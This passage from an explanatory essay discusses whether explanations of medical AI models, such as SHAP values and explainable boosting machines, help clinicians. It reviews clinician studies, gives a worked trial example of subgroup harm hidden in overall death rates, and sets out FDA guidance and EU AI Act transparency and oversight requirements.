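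Explanations can mislead doctors despite their expertise. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments. There is also evidence that some explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians used a language model's diagnoses in radiology cases. Physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw its standard output without an explanation. Accuracy was 9.7% lower with a list of alternative diagnoses than with the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Physicians can check an argument about a scan against the scan itself, which they can't do with a list of SHAP values.

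Most of this research concerns images, and the explanations were heat maps, examples or text. The closest evidence on SHAP comes from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), in which 63 surgeons and physicians made treatment decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. The researchers scored how far the doctors moved from their first answer towards the advice, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning full agreement. Among senior doctors, the average was 0.34 with the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP added, and 0.73 with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. For a doctor who planned to order two units of blood when the system recommended four, these averages would mean final orders of about 2.7, 3.1 and 3.5 units.

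SHAP seems to have made the advice more persuasive in this group. That is good for patients only if the advice was right, and the study measured acceptance rather than correctness. A hospital whose model is usually better than its doctors might want more persuasive advice, but that would also make the model's mistakes more harmful.

Better predictions may not change treatment. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* that a model's predictions helped clinicians estimate how long patients would live, but did not change their decisions about whether to refer patients to palliative care or discuss wishes for future care with them. All these results come from written cases or recorded images, so they don't show what happened to any patient, and none of the clinician studies tested an EBM.

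### Reading a model before anyone uses it

Defenders of explanation reply that most of these experiments test the wrong use. Showing a doctor six contributions during a consultation differs from having a team spend weeks examining a model before the hospital adopts it. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see the $350,000 coefficient and knew it would produce an absurd price. Their participants saw the same coefficient while estimating a price, but tended to miss the problem. This reply is compatible with Ghassemi's support for auditing and with Caruana's practice of having experts edit an EBM before doctors use it.

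*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians work with a black-box model, make clinician and model more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) likewise respond to critics who would leave explainable AI out of guidelines and standards. The experiments give only mixed support to the claim about accuracy. Justification is a separate benefit, because a doctor may owe a patient reasons even if giving them does not improve the treatment.

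Advocates of interpretable models also question what critics mean by validation, since a model can score well on past patients and still be unsafe to use. Those patients' outcomes partly reflect the treatment they received. This is a strong argument against relying on a high AUC from old records, but a weaker reply to London, who asks for prospective trials that measure patients' outcomes.

Even a good trial can miss what a reader would find, however. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition that kills 5% of them with intensive care and 20% without it, while 10% of all other patients die. A trial assigns 2,000 patients to usual care and 2,000 to a model that wrongly sends everyone with the condition home. The results would be, on average:

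| | Usual care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with the condition | 5 | 20 |
| Deaths among 1,900 other patients | 190 | 190 |
| Overall death rate | 9.75% | 10.5% |

Chance would typically make the two overall rates differ by about 0.95 percentage points, more than the 0.75 points that the model causes. The trial would probably show no clear difference, although the model had caused 15 deaths. If the model helped other patients, the trial might even show a benefit. Comparing only the patients with the condition would reveal the harm, but someone would have to think of doing that. A doctor who had seen on an EBM's graph that the condition lowered the predicted risk would know to make this comparison, and would probably object before the trial began. A SHAP plot of an ensemble could prompt the same objection.

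A trial would reveal problems that the model's graphs can't show, such as doctors ignoring the model or trusting it too much. It would also test the experts' edits, which can't be tested on records of past patients. But a trial that reports only overall results would be a poor substitute for reading the model.

Many medical models have had neither. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most AI-based devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that requires manufacturers to show, usually without a clinical trial, that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

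### What regulators ask for

American law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers meet this condition by describing the algorithm's logic or methods in plain language, along with the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the software show relevant patient information and identify any missing data.

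An EBM's list of contributions would be useful here, but the condition is about what the professional can review and doesn't require a particular kind of model. Software that fails the condition is not banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Babic and colleagues note that a substantial share of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 2021 used black-box models.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these non-binding principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

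The European Union's AI Act has binding requirements for high-risk systems. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.
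- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

The right in Article 86 covers only certain uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. It does not cover a diagnostic program that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

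The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

None of these American or European rules requires an inherently interpretable model. The Act does not specify a method of explanation, so a hospital could try to satisfy Article 86 with an EBM's contributions or with SHAP values for a tree ensemble, as long as the patient gets a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision. A list of log-odds from either model would mean little to most patients without a doctor to interpret it.
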